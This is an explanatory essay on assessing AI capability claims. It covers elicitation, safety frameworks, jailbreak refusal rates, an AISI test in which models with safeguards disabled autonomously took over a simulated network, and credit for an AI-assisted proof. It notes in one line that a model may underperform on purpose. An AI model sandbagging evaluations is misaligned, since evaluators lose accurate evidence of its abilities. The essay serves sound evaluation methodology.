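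One test is whether the training material could have supplied the ability the model later shows. The 20 worked solutions in each of Cai and colleagues' rounds didn't contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, but they may well have taught useful methods, so they probably both revealed existing ability and created some. Another test is to give the same training to a control model without the background knowledge. If it improves as much, the training probably created the ability. The difference between revealing an ability and creating one is a matter of degree, so a report that a model "can" do something after training should describe the training.

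### Arguing that a model can't do something

The same success rate can justify different decisions. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance, on each attempt, of writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. A company automating its security testing would be unwise to rely on one attempt. An attacker who can check the results in private and try 256 times has a 92 per cent chance of success. If every failed attempt set off an alarm, the attacker might get only one.

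AI developers have to make such decisions before releasing a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, every member company has published a safety framework that identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set the level of capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, and the company judges from the evidence whether a model has reached that level.

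To argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer can choose tests that any model capable of the dangerous task would pass, make a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance, and show that it still fails. But failing proves little if the tests are harder than the dangerous task or need skills that it doesn't. The elicitation also has to be at least as good as what the users the developer is worried about could manage. AISI found that performance kept rising with the token budget, so a developer who stops at a fixed number of tokens needs some reason to think that attackers wouldn't use ten times as many. A model may also underperform on purpose.

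A developer's safety argument needs a margin for improvements that people discover after the release, and the size of that margin depends on the kind of release. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can control who trains the model further. If it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model, so the argument has to cover any ability a determined group could add. This includes abilities that the training creates rather than reveals, because the harm to victims is much the same either way.

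A model may also refuse a task that it is able to do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that use *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 59 per cent. These refusal rates are useful evidence about what the public can get from the model, but they don't measure what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

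In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar distinction to artificial general intelligence. One of their principles for defining it is to focus on potential, not deployment. A system qualifies if it can demonstrably do the required tasks well enough, even if nobody has put it to work. Otherwise, whether it qualified would depend on laws, public acceptance and safety concerns, which are not facts about its abilities. They use "potential" to mean what a system can already do rather than what it could learn to do. The principle seems right for a definition, but realistic tests are still needed because a system that succeeds in a laboratory may fail in an office.

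### What a claim of success has to include

In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had strong security controls and no planted way in, unlike the one Mythos Preview had beaten in April.

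Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. That result puts its success rate above about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The median run took 15.4 hours, so the five hours in the headline can't be typical.

In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models started on a computer with access to the test network but no passwords for it. Their one narrow goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research department's systems. They worked without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

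Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, human or artificial, to respond to an intrusion. One important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models pass themselves off as machines inside the network and skip a stage of the attack that AISI had meant them to complete.

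Because of that error, the test shows that the models could take over the network AISI built, but not necessarily the one it designed. Their success is still genuine, since nobody told them about the error and luck is unlikely to produce the same result 12 times. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also holds if that model faced the same router. But its failures don't show that it would fail with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

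Other conditions may have made the result an underestimate. AISI says better software around the models, more money or a human guide could improve it. The network was also unusual because it was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users. Most organisations depend on cloud services, which might be easier or harder to attack.

The result therefore supports a strong claim about what these models can do in such a network without active defenders. It doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions, and AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. It would take another test to show how the models would fare against a company whose security team was watching.

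### Whose ability does a joint success show?

The models in AISI's test had no human help, so the credit for their results is theirs alone. Credit is harder to assign for the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Levent Alpöge as saying that he discovered it "working with Claude". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge started the search in an easier setting, then steered it to another where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with an essential suggestion near the end of the proof.

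This one success is enough to show that Alpöge and Claude together could prove the hypothesis, because nobody produces 17 million lines of valid proof by luck. It doesn't show how often they would succeed with other famous problems. To estimate that, one would need to know how many they had tried.

Dividing the credit between them is harder. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years without success, which is strong evidence that Claude made a difference, but not that it could have succeeded without someone to choose the setting. Researchers could test that by giving the same model the problem with no guidance, or with guidance from an ordinary graduate student. Now that the proof is public, neither experiment would be quite fair unless the model had never seen it, and a single failure would prove little. Researchers could more easily compare mathematicians working alone, models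 working alone, and pairs of the two on many less famous unsolved problems.

Even perfect results might not tell us how to divide the credit between Alpöge and Claude. Suppose neither would ever have found the proof alone, but together they were certain to find it. The ability to prove the theorem would then belong to the pair, and splitting the credit equally would be a convention rather than a measurement of either one's ability.
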